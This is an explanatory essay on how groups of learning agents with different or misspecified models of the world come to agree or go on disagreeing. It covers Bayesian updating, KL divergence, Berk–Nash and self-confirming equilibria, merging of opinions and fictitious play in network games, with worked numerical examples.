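# How groups with different models of the world learn together, and whether their differences last

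## What does it mean for groups in one population to hold different models of the world?

Economic theorists, drawing on statistics and evolutionary game theory, study how populations learn when their members hold different models of the world. The members see the same or similar events but have different ideas of how those events come about. Theorists ask whether experience eventually removes these differences, whether groups that do well displace groups that do badly, and when groups go on disagreeing. Economists call the members agents, meaning anything that learns from what it observes and then chooses what to do, such as a person, a firm or a computer program.

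These errors are ordinary. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, mention workers who mistake a progressive tax for a flat one and so work too much, and buyers who think price and quality are unrelated and so may bid too low. Theorists were slow to find a common way to analyze such errors. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, trace one origin of the approach to the economist Frank Hahn, who proposed in 1973 that an equilibrium is a state in which incoming data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. By then statisticians had worked out what a learner ends up believing when every theory under consideration is wrong, but economists did not yet use the result systematically.

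### Models and beliefs

In this literature, a model is the set of explanations that an agent considers possible. Each explanation assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and is usually described by one or a few numbers, called parameters. For a coin, the parameter is the probability of heads, and a model might contain just two values, 0.3 and 0.6. A belief is how the agent distributes probability over the explanations in its model. For example, it might assign a probability of one half to each value today, and nine-tenths to 0.6 next week.

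Data change an agent's beliefs but not its model, at least if the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the old probability of each explanation by a factor that depends on the data, so an explanation that starts with probability zero stays at zero. As Fudenberg and Lanzani point out, such an agent can never come to give any weight to a process outside the model.

A model is correctly specified if it includes the process that generates the data, and misspecified if it doesn't. Whether an agent's model is correctly specified tells us little about how well informed the agent is. For example, someone who thinks a coin's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1 has a correctly specified model but knows nothing useful before the first toss. If the coin is fair, someone certain that the probability is 0.501 has a misspecified model, yet predicts the tosses almost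 as well as someone who knows the coin is fair. That person won't learn anything about the coin from the tosses, because their model allows only one probability. A group is the set of agents who share a model.

### How a learner chooses among wrong explanations

The standard rule is Bayesian updating. After each observation, the agent multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. Take the model with 0.3 and 0.6, starting at even odds. A head is twice as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3, so it doubles the odds on 0.6. A tail has probability 0.4 under 0.6 and 0.7 under 0.3, so it multiplies those odds by 4/7. One head and one tail therefore multiply the odds by 8/7. A balanced run of tosses, which neither explanation predicts, pushes the agent steadily towards 0.6, and after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds on 0.6 are about 794 to 1.

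The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on this push. If p(y) is the true probability of an outcome y and q(y) the probability under some explanation, then

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is the average amount, per observation, by which the explanation falls short of the truth in log-probability. It equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. It is not a distance in the everyday sense. If a coin really lands heads 90% of the time, 0.99 is nearer to the truth than 0.80 on the number line, yet its divergence is about 0.144 against 0.037, because an explanation that makes tails a one-in-a-hundred event pays heavily each time a tail turns up.

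The central theorem comes from Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. As data accumulate, the agent's belief ends up confined to a particular set of parameters, which may contain more than one point. In the usual modern statement, these are the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This happens because the log of the odds between two explanations is a sum with one term per observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches the difference between their two divergences, so after t observations the odds on the worse explanation shrink roughly like e^(−t × difference). This holds even if the better explanation is false.

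The version of the theorem that Esponda and Pouzo prove in their survey assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process, that the agent starts with some weight near every explanation in the model, and that no explanation rules out something that can happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved the same kind of concentration, under extra conditions, for models too large to describe with a finite number of parameters.

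### Two groups and a fair coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in public, again and again, and everyone sees every toss. Group A allows only 0.3 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Group B allows only 0.45 and 0.8. For a fair coin the divergence of a candidate q simplifies to −0.5 ln(4q(1−q)), which gives these values:

| Group | Candidate probability of heads | KL divergence from a fair coin |
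| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.3 | 0.087 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.223 |

Group A settles on 0.6 and group B on 0.45. B settles faster because the gap between its two candidates is more than three times as wide. After 100 evenly split tosses, B's odds are about three billion to one. From then on, more tosses only make each group surer of its own answer. A member of A would pay 52 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, a member of B would sell it at that price, and a million more tosses would not change either one's mind. Shared data can do a great deal to produce agreement, but only when the groups' models allow it.

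Bayesian updating compares the candidates in a model only with one another and does not test whether all of them fit badly. An agent whose model has no better candidate can therefore keep believing that a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 after 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, even though the agent should have expected 6,000 and the shortfall is about 20 standard deviations. A person might notice the poor fit, but Esponda and Pouzo state that the agents in this body of theory do not consider that their model might be wrong. They think this is natural for a bias the agent is unaware of, and less so for people who know that their model is an approximation. I find the assumption hard to defend for the coin beyond a few hundred tosses, but easier to accept for a salary history or a sales record, where the data are few and noisy.

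Whether the gap lasts also depends on whether learners follow Bayes' rule. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) analyses learners who underreact, moving only a small part of the way towards the Bayesian answer after each observation. When that part is very small, their beliefs are nearly always close to the best-fitting mixture of candidates, which can fit far better than any single candidate. In the coin example, members of A would put about one-third of their belief on 0.3 and two-thirds on 0.6, while members of B would put about six-sevenths on 0.45 and one-seventh on 0.8. Both mixtures put the chance of heads at exactly one half, so the groups would agree about the next toss while sharing no explanation. But learners who follow a different underreacting rule, a special case of one due to the economist David Grether, end up with the same beliefs as Bayesians.

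If the model instead contains only 0.25 and 0.75, both have a divergence of about 0.144, so they fit equally well. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail cuts them to a third, so a lead of ten heads takes even odds to about 59,000 to 1. But the lead of heads over tails is a random walk with no drift, so it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any limit in either direction. The agent's belief therefore swings forever between near-certainty in 0.75 and near-certainty in 0.25, whatever the starting odds. Esponda and Pouzo credit this kind of example to Berk, who used one to show that beliefs need not converge.

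If the tied explanations instead make identical predictions, no toss can favour either. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies this case for models with a continuum of parameters. A worker with a stalled career can explain it by having no ability, whatever her circumstances, or by having positive ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit perfectly. The first needs one coincidence (ability must equal zero), and the second needs two (ability and circumstances must each take a particular value). After t observations, the parameters that still fit reasonably well form a strip of width about 1/√t around the first explanation, but only a small disc, with area about 1/t, around the second. As t grows, the worker puts more and more probability on the strip relative to the disc, and she comes to blame herself. Jin's general result is that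 belief concentrates on explanations that need fewer coincidences and still fit well when those coincidences hold only approximately.

### When behaviour settles

In most of life, what people do determines what they see, unlike in a coin toss, where nobody's guess affects how the coin lands. Beliefs and behaviour therefore have to settle together. Two definitions of a settled state recur throughout the subject.

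Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined a state in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that occurs in play but may be wrong about what would have occurred otherwise. For example, suppose a seller's average weekly sales are 42 minus 4 times the price. She considers any straight-line relation possible, so her model contains the truth, but she has come to believe that sales are 36 minus 3 times the price. Given that belief, the best price is 6, at which she expects to sell 18 units, and on average she does. A price of 5.25 would earn her more, but she never tries it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows more generally that an agent who repeats one action forever cannot distinguish among a line of parameter pairs that fit the resulting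 data equally well.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents whose models exclude the truth. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given a belief that puts all its weight on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the data that equilibrium behaviour generates. One of their examples is a worker who mistakes a progressive tax for a flat one. For illustration, suppose income equals effort plus a random shock that averages zero, the tax is a quarter of income squared, and the cost of effort is half of effort squared. At an effort of 0.8, the worker pays about 20% of income on average, so 20% is the best-fitting flat rate. An effort of 0.8 would be optimal if the tax were a flat 20%, so the worker's belief and effort form a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the true rate on an extra unit of income is about 40%, and a worker who understood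 the schedule would choose an effort of two-thirds.

Unlike the seller, this worker sees evidence against her view. She pays a higher rate in good years than in bad ones, but she puts the difference down to chance. By contrast, Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the model contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. They also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may not converge. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Sales at 2 lead to a demand estimate that makes 10 look better, and sales at 10 lead to one that makes 2 look better, so the price never settles. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the price is 2 in 35 periods out of 36.

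### What can coexist

"Coexistence" covers three situations, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

Agents who share a model may still hold different beliefs. Suppose a second seller in an identical town considers the same demand lines possible but believes that sales are 28 minus 2 times the price. She charges 7, sells the 14 units she expects, and has no more reason to reconsider than the seller who charges 6. If the two compare records, they will come to agree, since only one line passes through both points and it is the true one. Fudenberg and Kamada (2018), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium with heterogeneous beliefs*, make the same distinction for games among large populations. Agents in the same role end up with a common belief if they pool what they observe, but if each sees only her own matches, agents who started out identical can keep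 different beliefs even after many rounds.

Agents may instead belong to fixed groups that hold different models, as in the coin example. Comparing records there does not reduce their disagreement, because everyone has already seen the same record. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) gives a criterion for working out long-run beliefs in such populations from the form of the misspecification.

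The models may also stay the same while the share of the population using each one changes. Bayesian learning cannot cause this, because it only shifts probability within a model. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that Bayesian learning alone would preserve every misspecification forever. Shares change through selection or switching. Under selection, models spread when their users earn more. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), each agent keeps one model for life, and a model's share rises or falls with the true payoffs of the agents who hold it. Under switching, individuals compare models and can change the one they use. Ba finds in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that a wrong model can persist even when individuals compare it with the correct one and have unlimited data.

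The two processes can affect the same pair of groups quite differently. If everyone is paid a dollar for calling the fair coin correctly, members of A always call heads and members of B always call tails. Each side wins half the time, so selection favours neither group. If A's members instead buy those 52-cent tickets from B's, they lose two cents a toss on average, and A shrinks. Now suppose there are no payoffs and people move to whichever model fits the record better. After 1,000 evenly split tosses, B's favoured value makes the record almost five million times as probable as A's does. Everyone in A moves to B, and the whole population agrees on 0.45, although the true value is 0.5.

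## When does shared experience make beliefs agree?

Groups A and B watch the same fair coin and never agree about the next toss, because their models have no possible values in common. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesian observers of the same data will come to agree if they start with enough in common, even if their opinions are otherwise far apart.

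### What the observers must have in common

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives a modern statement of the theorem. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two observers assign to everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. Suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with probability one according to Q, the observers' forecasts of the entire future merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, so that the two agree on which events have probability zero, each observer is certain that their forecasts will merge.

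For example, suppose two observers both think that a coin's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. One considers every value equally likely. The other starts out as if she had already seen 19 heads and one tail, so she gives the first toss a 91% chance of heads. After 50 heads and 50 tails, her forecast is down to 57%. After 5,000 of each, it is 50.1%, and the first observer's is 50%.

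The theorem holds because of the ratio between the probabilities that the two observers originally gave to the record so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio approaches a finite number above zero as the record grows. The observers' forecasts can't stay apart, because that would keep changing the ratio.

Groups A and B fail the condition because it covers infinite sequences of tosses as well as finite ones. Both groups give some probability to every finite run. But A is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.3 or 0.6, and B is certain that it will be 0.45 or 0.8, so each is certain of something the other rules out.

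The guarantee refers to the observers' own probabilities, so it is useful only if the data come from a process that they consider possible. Take two observers who believe that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, one starting at even odds and the other at 9 to 1 in favour of 0.75. They agree on what is possible, so each is certain that their forecasts will merge. If the coin is in fact fair, they are both wrong. Heads and tails draw level infinitely often, and each time they do, the observers return to their starting odds and forecast heads at 50% and 70%.

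Merging in this sense is a strict requirement. An observer who is certain that the coin is fair and one who considers every probability of heads equally likely will soon make almost the same forecast for the next toss. But they will never agree about the whole future, because the first is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half and the second gives that event probability zero. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) introduces a weaker notion that covers only events in the near future and allows disagreement on rare dates, which is enough for anyone betting on the next toss. Neither kind of merging requires the observers to agree on why things happen.

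### Learning to predict other players

In a game, the data include the choices of other people, who are learning too. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) extends the idea of merging to games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the opponents' strategies, where a strategy is a rule for what to do after every possible history. If those beliefs are compatible with the opponents' actual strategies, players who use Bayesian updating eventually predict play accurately. If they also know their own payoffs and respond optimally, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

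For two players, Kalai and Lehrer put the condition more simply: each player's beliefs must contain "a grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the opponent's actual strategy. This probability can be small. Suppose a shopkeeper chooses a high or a low price each week, and her rival always copies her price from the week before. She gives this strategy a probability of 1% and gives the other 99% to his tossing a coin. Each week of copying doubles the odds in favour of the copying strategy. After 10 weeks they are about 10 to 1, and after 20 weeks they are more than 10,000 to 1. She still learns only what he does along the path they actually follow.

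The condition is harder to meet than the example suggests. A rival who is also optimising chooses his strategy based on his beliefs about hers, and she must have considered that strategy possible in advance. Theorists have since found very simple games in which rational players who don't know each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

### Averaging the same observation

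In smooth fictitious play, a simpler kind of learning, each agent assumes that opponents choose actions with fixed but unknown frequencies, estimates those frequencies with a running average of what opponents do, and responds to the estimate. The assumption is false while everyone is still learning. In the terms used here, the agents share a misspecified model and differ only in their beliefs.

Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games*, studied this rule in networks of very large populations. Agents play two-player games against members of the populations next to their own, and they observe the average play of each of those populations. An agent keeps a weight for each action s that a neighbouring population might take. In every period she adds to that weight the average probability x̄ₛ with which the population played s. Her belief μₛ is the weight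 on s divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weights sum to L at the start, they sum to L + t after t periods, and the belief changes by

μₛ(t+1) = μₛ(t) + [x̄ₛ(t) − μₛ(t)] / (L + t + 1).

The initial weight L measures how much experience the agent's first opinion counts as. Suppose L = 9 and an agent believes that her opponents play an action 70% of the time. If she then sees them play it 50% of the time, she lowers her belief to 68%.

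She then works out the expected payoff uₛ of each of her own actions and chooses by the logit rule, which plays action s with probability

exp(βuₛ) / Σᵣ exp(βuᵣ),

where the sum runs over all her actions. The number β sets how sharply she responds to payoffs. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always takes the action that looks best. At β = 10, an advantage of 0.1 in expected payoff makes an action about 2.7 times as likely as its rival.

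Suppose two agents begin with the same L but different beliefs about a neighbouring population. Both move towards the same observation x̄ₛ at the same rate. If we treat time as continuous, each belief changes at the rate (x̄ₛ − μₛ)/(L + t + 1). Subtract one agent's equation from the other's and x̄ₛ cancels, which leaves an equation for the gap d between them:

dd/dt = −d / (L + t + 1), so d(t) = d(0) × (L + 1)/(L + t + 1).

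Every agent's distance from the mean belief shrinks by this same factor. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it shrinks by the square of the factor:

Var(t) = Var(0) × [(L + 1)/(L + t + 1)]².

With L = 9, the factor at t = 90 is 10/100, and 1% of the initial variance is left. (Applying the update one period at a time gives [L/(L + t)]² instead, or about 0.8%.) Beliefs converge slowly compared with the coin examples, where the odds on a worse explanation fall exponentially. The gap halves in the first 10 periods but takes 990 to fall to 1% of its starting size. Agents who begin with different values of L also come to agree, because the shared record eventually outweighs both starting points, but the formula is no longer exact for them.

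The derivation doesn't use payoffs. Hu and colleagues stress that earlier work on consensus usually gave people a reason to match one another, whereas their agents come to agree even in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The shape of the network doesn't matter either. Members of one population end up with the same beliefs and the same probabilities of choosing each action, although different populations may behave differently because they face different neighbours. So if a population plays two actions equally often, every member ends up playing each action half the time, rather than half the members always playing one and half always playing the other.

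### Lost differences can still decide the outcome

The initial disagreement disappears, but it can determine which choice the players settle on. Hu and colleagues show this with a stag hunt game between two populations. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets nothing. In both populations, players initially believe, on average, that an opponent has a 30% chance of hunting stag. When the variance of these initial beliefs is 0.01, nearly everyone ends up hunting stag. When it is about 0.0005, nearly everyone ends up hunting hare, which is worse for all of them.

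The payoffs explain why. An agent who puts the chance of stag at q expects 4q from stag and 1 + q from hare, so stag looks better when q is above one-third. Hu and colleagues set β to 10, so if everyone believed exactly 30%, agents would hunt stag about 27% of the time. That is less than they expected, so their beliefs would fall, and they would hunt stag even less. With the wide spread, many agents start well above one-third and hunt stag almost always. Those far below one-third almost never hunt it, but their rate can't fall below zero, so they lower the average less than the first group raises it. On average, agents hunt stag about 37% of the time in the first period, which is more than the average agent expected, so beliefs rise. With the narrow spread, they hunt it about 29% of the time, and beliefs fall.

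Hu and colleagues also mapped the outcomes for many starting averages, with variances of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. Larger variances widened the range of starting averages that led to stag. They conclude that initial disagreement helps a population reach the better equilibrium, but this depends on the payoffs. They call hare the "risk dominant" choice, which normally means the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. With these payoffs, stag is risk dominant by that definition, because it earns 2 on average against such an opponent and hare earns 1.5.

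Suppose instead that hunting hare pays one unit more, whatever the opponent does. Hunting stag together is still best for both players, but hunting stag is now worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent will do the same is above two-thirds. If the average belief in stag starts at 70%, a wide spread of beliefs now leads the population to hunt hare, while a narrow spread leads it to hunt stag. The new game exactly mirrors the old one, so disagreement can lead a population to the worse outcome as easily as to the better one.

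In other games the starting beliefs make no difference to the outcome. Hu and colleagues simulated five populations of 1,000 agents each, arranged in a line and playing a version of matching pennies. The population at one end always plays heads, and the one at the other end always plays tails. Agents in the three middle populations gain a point for matching the next population and a point for differing from the previous one, and lose a point each time they fail to do either. The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In all of them the second and fourth populations play tails, which leaves the third indifferent, so it may play heads with any probability. Hu and colleagues gave the third population several different sets of initial beliefs and ran 100 simulations of each. Its members always ended up playing heads half the time. The logit rule explains this, since under it an agent who is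 indifferent between two actions plays them equally often.

This result illustrates a theorem by Hu and colleagues about quantal response equilibria. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone follows the logit rule and all beliefs about other populations match what those populations do. The theorem states that if each population is a single agent, beliefs converge to a unique equilibrium of this kind in every zero-sum network game, even if some players' payoffs must be rescaled to sum to zero. Hu and colleagues also prove that beliefs converge, though not always to a unique equilibrium, when the two players in each pair receive the same payoff and the network is a star, with one population linked to all the others.

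These proofs and the continuous-time variance formula are exact, but the extension to populations whose members start with different beliefs is approximate. It needs an equation for the average belief, which depends on average play. Because the logit rule is nonlinear, average play depends on the whole distribution of beliefs, including skewness and other higher moments. Hu and colleagues keep only the mean and variance and treat the rest as negligible.

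This shortcut looks harmless for the long-run theorems, because every belief converges to the mean and the omitted terms vanish along with the variance. It matters more for the map of stag hunt outcomes, because beliefs are still widely spread in the early periods, which decide those outcomes. In the wide-spread example, the full distribution gives 37% stag hunting in the first period, while an approximation that uses only the mean and variance of the belief in stag gives 68%. The direction is right, but the size is badly off, so the exact boundaries in the map deserve little trust. The direct comparison of a wide and a narrow spread is more reliable, because there Hu and colleagues solved numerically for the whole distribution and checked the results against simulations of individual agents.

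### When agents see only their own matches

People rarely observe a population's average behaviour. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, studied agents who learn by nearly the same rule but see only what their own opponents do. In their simplest case, two populations are the same size, and each agent meets a random member of the other population in every period. They prove that, with probability one, all agents in a population come to hold the same beliefs, however small the population is.

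In any given period, all the agents face the same pool of opponents, so their records differ only by luck. These differences shrink more slowly than the effect of different starting opinions. If opponents play an action half the time, two agents' records will typically differ by about 7 percentage points after 100 matches and 0.7 after 10,000.

This result requires long memory. Fudenberg and Takahashi describe agents who want to do the opposite of their opponents and who respond only to their last match. If k of them play one action this period and the rest play the other, then k will play that other action next period, so the split between them never closes.

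Agreement is also harder to reach within a single population, because agents don't play against themselves, so each faces a slightly different pool of opponents. With M agents and uniform random matching, two agents' pools can differ by at most 1/(M − 1). Let K be the steepest slope of the response rule, so that a small difference in beliefs produces a difference in behaviour up to K times as large. Differences disappear over time if K/(M − 1) < 1, or equivalently if M > K + 1.

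Fudenberg and Takahashi tested this limit in simulations of a game that pays 1 when two players choose different actions and 0 when they choose the same one. They used the logit rule with β = 7, which gives K = 3.5, so the theorem guarantees agreement for five or more agents. With three agents, the typical gap between the highest and lowest belief was 0.46 after 10,000 periods and about the same after 100,000. This fits a stable state in which the agents put the chance that an opponent plays the first action at about 27%, 50% and 73%. The agent who believes 27% nearly always plays the first action, the one who believes 73% almost never does, and the third plays it half the time. Each agent is right about the opponents she meets, and because those opponents really do differ, the disagreement is permanent.

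With five or more agents, the gap kept shrinking, but slowly. Even with eight agents, it was still noticeable after 10,000 periods, and running the simulations ten times longer reduced the typical gap by at least 40%. A guarantee of eventual agreement may therefore be of little use in predicting what an observer would see in a laboratory experiment or over a few years in a market.

Fudenberg and Takahashi extend their condition to networks in which some pairs meet more often than others. The more two agents' sets of opponents differ, the less sharply agents must respond to their beliefs for the theorem to guarantee agreement. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Hu, Soh and Piliouras give an extreme case. If four agents form two pairs and each learns only from its partner, the two pairs may never come to share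 a belief, even if all four use the same rule.

Initial beliefs, and how confidently agents hold them, can decide the outcome here too. In another set of simulations by Fudenberg and Takahashi, four agents earned 1 for choosing the same action as their opponent and 0 otherwise. Three of them weakly expected action A, with an initial weight of 1. The fourth expected B, and her weight varied. She needed a weight of about 15 for the group to be equally likely to settle on A or B, and about 30 when everyone could see every match. In that case, an early match between two of the others usually moved all four agents towards A. When she played one of them, the two watching usually saw one A and one B, so they still leaned towards A.

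Agents who agree may also keep changing their beliefs together. Fudenberg and Takahashi show this for a version of rock-scissors-paper with unequal stakes. If agents respond sharply enough to their beliefs, those beliefs become identical, but play cycles forever. The agents keep assuming that their opponents play each move with a fixed frequency, though Fudenberg and Takahashi concede that real people might eventually notice the pattern.

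### Learning from one's own payoffs

Agents can also learn without forming beliefs about their opponents. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents who keep a regret score for each action, which measures how much more that action would have earned on average than what they actually did. They choose by applying the logit rule to these scores. Differences between agents vanish here as well. An agent's own earnings enter all her scores equally, so they don't affect her choice. Her choice depends only on how the actions compare against average play, and that comparison is the same for everyone in the population, whatever they chose.

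Cross learning and Q-learning use less information. In Cross learning, an agent who takes an action raises that action's probability in proportion to the payoff she receives and lowers the probabilities of the others. In basic Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and updates only the estimate for the action she just took. Hu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of both rules in single populations and report that differences between agents generally persist. The evidence is a proof in some cases and a numerical example in others.

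Suppose that, in a simple case of Cross learning, two actions always pay 0.5 and an agent takes the first with probability 0.9. If she takes the first action, that probability rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.95. If she takes the second, it falls by half, to 0.45. The average of these results, weighted by how likely they are, is still 0.9, so her probability does not move, on average, towards that of agents who started elsewhere. She eventually settles on one action permanently, with a 90% chance that it is the first. If all members of a population start at 0.5, about half end up always taking the first action and the rest always take the second.

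## Can groups disagree for ever because neither sees the evidence that would correct it?

In fictitious play, agents see what their opponents do whichever action they take themselves, but in ordinary life people often learn about an option only by choosing it. A worker who expects a firm to treat her badly may never apply, and so may never get the evidence that would change her mind. Two groups can disagree for ever in this way, even if everyone uses Bayes' rule and everyone's model contains the truth.

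### Optimists and pessimists

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, give a simple case. An agent can stay out and get 0, or go in and get 2 or −1 at random. Going in is worthwhile if the chance of getting 2 is above one-third. Agents who go in learn that chance, but agents who believe it is below one-third stay out and see nothing that contradicts them.

Suppose the true chance of a good result is 60%, so going in earns 0.8 on average. All agents think the chance could be anything between 0 and 1, and in each period they take whichever option looks better at that moment. Optimists start as if they had seen two good results and two bad ones, so they put the chance at 50% and go in. Pessimists start as if they had seen one good result and four bad ones, so they put the chance at 20%, expect to lose 0.4 by going in, and stay out. After 100 periods, an optimist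 with average luck has seen 60 good results and puts the chance at 59.6%, while a pessimist has seen no results and still puts it at 20%.

About one optimist in ten has a bad enough run at some point to become a pessimist and quit for good. For example, three bad results at the very start cut an optimist's estimate to two-sevenths, and she stops going in. No pessimist ever becomes an optimist. If the true chance were only 20%, every optimist would eventually quit. Experience therefore corrects people who are too optimistic about an option, but not those who are too pessimistic to try it. A new model wouldn't obviously help the pessimists either, since their current one already fits everything they have seen.

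### One belief for each role, or many

Levine and Fudenberg developed self-confirming equilibrium to describe where this kind of learning can end in a game. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, players can be wrong about how someone would respond to a move that nobody makes, and different players can be wrong in different ways.

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes a game in which such errors can keep an arrangement in place. It can be told as a story about two business partners, who each earn 1 for as long as they stay together. If either ends the partnership, an arbitrator gives 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. The first partner stays because she thinks the arbitrator would favour the second, and the second stays because he thinks the arbitrator would favour the first. At least one of them is mistaken. If the arbitrator would favour the first partner with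 probability p, leaving is worth 3p to her and 3(1 − p) to him, and one of these is at least 1.5, which is more than the 1 from staying. They don't discover the mistake while they stay together, because the arbitrator never has to choose between them.

If the partners knew the arbitrator's interests, they might work out the answer. If the arbitrator gains by favouring the second partner no matter who ended the partnership, the arbitrator will do so, and once both partners realise this, the second one leaves. But if the arbitrator would prefer a different winner depending on who left, and can't tell who did, the arbitrator has to choose based on a guess. The partners can then go on disagreeing about that choice even though they know exactly what the arbitrator wants.

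In this example one person fills each role, so each role has one belief. Theorists call this version of the equilibrium unitary. With only two players, its outcome is always one that some Nash equilibrium would also produce. In the heterogeneous version, each role has many agents, and each agent's beliefs need to fit only what she sees when she makes her own choices. The example of the optimists and pessimists requires the heterogeneous version because, as Dekel and colleagues point out, a single decision maker who sometimes goes in must know the payoff from going in, so she wouldn't also stay out unless the two options were equally good. A unitary equilibrium can therefore have everyone in or everyone out, but not a lasting mixture.

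Fudenberg and Kamada give a similar example with brokers. A broker decides whether to enter a market, and if she does, a seller and a buyer negotiate. She earns 1 if they negotiate efficiently, loses 1 if they don't, and gets 0 if she stays out. Sellers and buyers always negotiate efficiently, but half the brokers stay out because they expect the negotiations to go badly. If brokers pooled their records, all of them would enter.

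Different beliefs within a role can matter even when everyone in that role behaves the same way. In another of Fudenberg and Kamada's examples, tax attorneys with dishonest clients can file safe or risky returns. Auditors check the risky returns together with honest ones and can't tell them apart, so they make an effort only if enough of the returns are likely to be dishonest. Every attorney files safe returns, so the auditors see only honest ones and make no effort. A risky return would therefore pay an attorney more than a safe one.

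No attorney files a risky return, because each believes that all the others do and that the auditors must be working hard. Each assumes that the others take the risk because they expect clients to fire a cautious attorney. She never sees how hard an auditor works, so she sees no evidence against her belief. Fudenberg and Kamada assume that players know one another's payoffs and reason from them. If the attorneys also shared a single belief, they would know that nobody files risky returns, conclude that the auditors were idle, and start filing risky returns themselves.

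### How much disagreement feedback allows

How far apart players' beliefs can stay depends on what they see after each round. Dekel and colleagues start with the two extremes. Players must end up with correct beliefs about chance events if they always see the outcomes, but they can believe anything if they see nothing, not even their own payoffs.

Between the extremes, people may see enough to agree about what others do but not about why they do it. In one of Dekel and colleagues' games, a well-informed player moves left or right, each half the time, depending on something that only she observes. Two onlookers can each take a sure 0.75 or make a bet. The first's bet pays 1 if she moves left, and the second's pays 1 if she moves right. If each is 90% sure of winning, both expect 0.9 from the bet, so both bet. If they can see her moves, they learn that each bet wins only half the time, and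 both take the sure payment. They may still disagree about how often the hidden event occurs, but the disagreement no longer affects what they do.

Dekel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people see one another's actions, and each person's payoff depends only on those actions and on her own characteristics, then a self-confirming equilibrium always leads to the same behaviour as a Nash equilibrium with correct beliefs. The same is true if people see only their own payoffs, as long as every combination of actions and chance events gives a different payoff. The pessimists can stay wrong because staying out pays 0 whatever would have happened inside, which breaks this last condition.

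Betting also limits disagreement. Fudenberg and Levine note that purely speculative trade can't continue in a self-confirming equilibrium, because somebody must lose on average and will notice. In the coin example, members of group A can keep losing money on their 52-cent tickets for ever, but only because their model excludes the truth.

### Families and traders

*Social Mobility and Redistributive Politics* (Piketty, 1995) uses a similar mechanism to explain why voters disagree about redistribution. In the model, families use their own history of rising and falling incomes to judge how much income depends on effort and how much on factors fixed in advance. In the long run, "left-wing dynasties", which believe effort matters less and vote for more redistribution, coexist with "right-wing dynasties".

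A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both beliefs can last. Suppose the chance of a high income is 0.2 plus 0.5 times effort, a high income is worth 1 more than a low one, and an effort of e lowers the family's payoff by e²/2. A family that believes the multiplier on effort is b will choose an effort of b, so the best effort is 0.5. A right-wing family believes that the chance is 0.14 plus 0.6 times effort. It chooses an effort of 0.6 and expects to succeed half the time, which it does. A left-wing family believes that the chance is 0.26 plus 0.2 times effort. It chooses an effort of 0.2 and expects to succeed 30% of the time, which it does.

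The left-wing family thinks that effort makes little difference, so it thinks that high taxes do little harm. It can therefore vote for higher taxes without caring more about equality than the right-wing family does. An earlier version of the paper, Piketty (1994), uses this to explain why rich and poor people claim the same principles of justice but vote differently. Piketty also uses the model to explain why a person's vote depends on her experience of social mobility as well as her present income. The result depends on families learning mainly from their own histories. As with the two sellers who charged 6 and 7, comparing the two families' records would reveal the true relation.

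Artificial agents can settle into the same kind of error. Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, studied a market in which agents exchange goods. In a conjectural equilibrium, each agent's expectations about how the others will respond are correct for the actions the agents actually take. Wellman and Hu added an agent that builds a model of how the others respond to it. The market reliably settled down, but where it settled depended heavily on this agent's initial beliefs, which could leave it better or worse off than if it had never tried to model the others.

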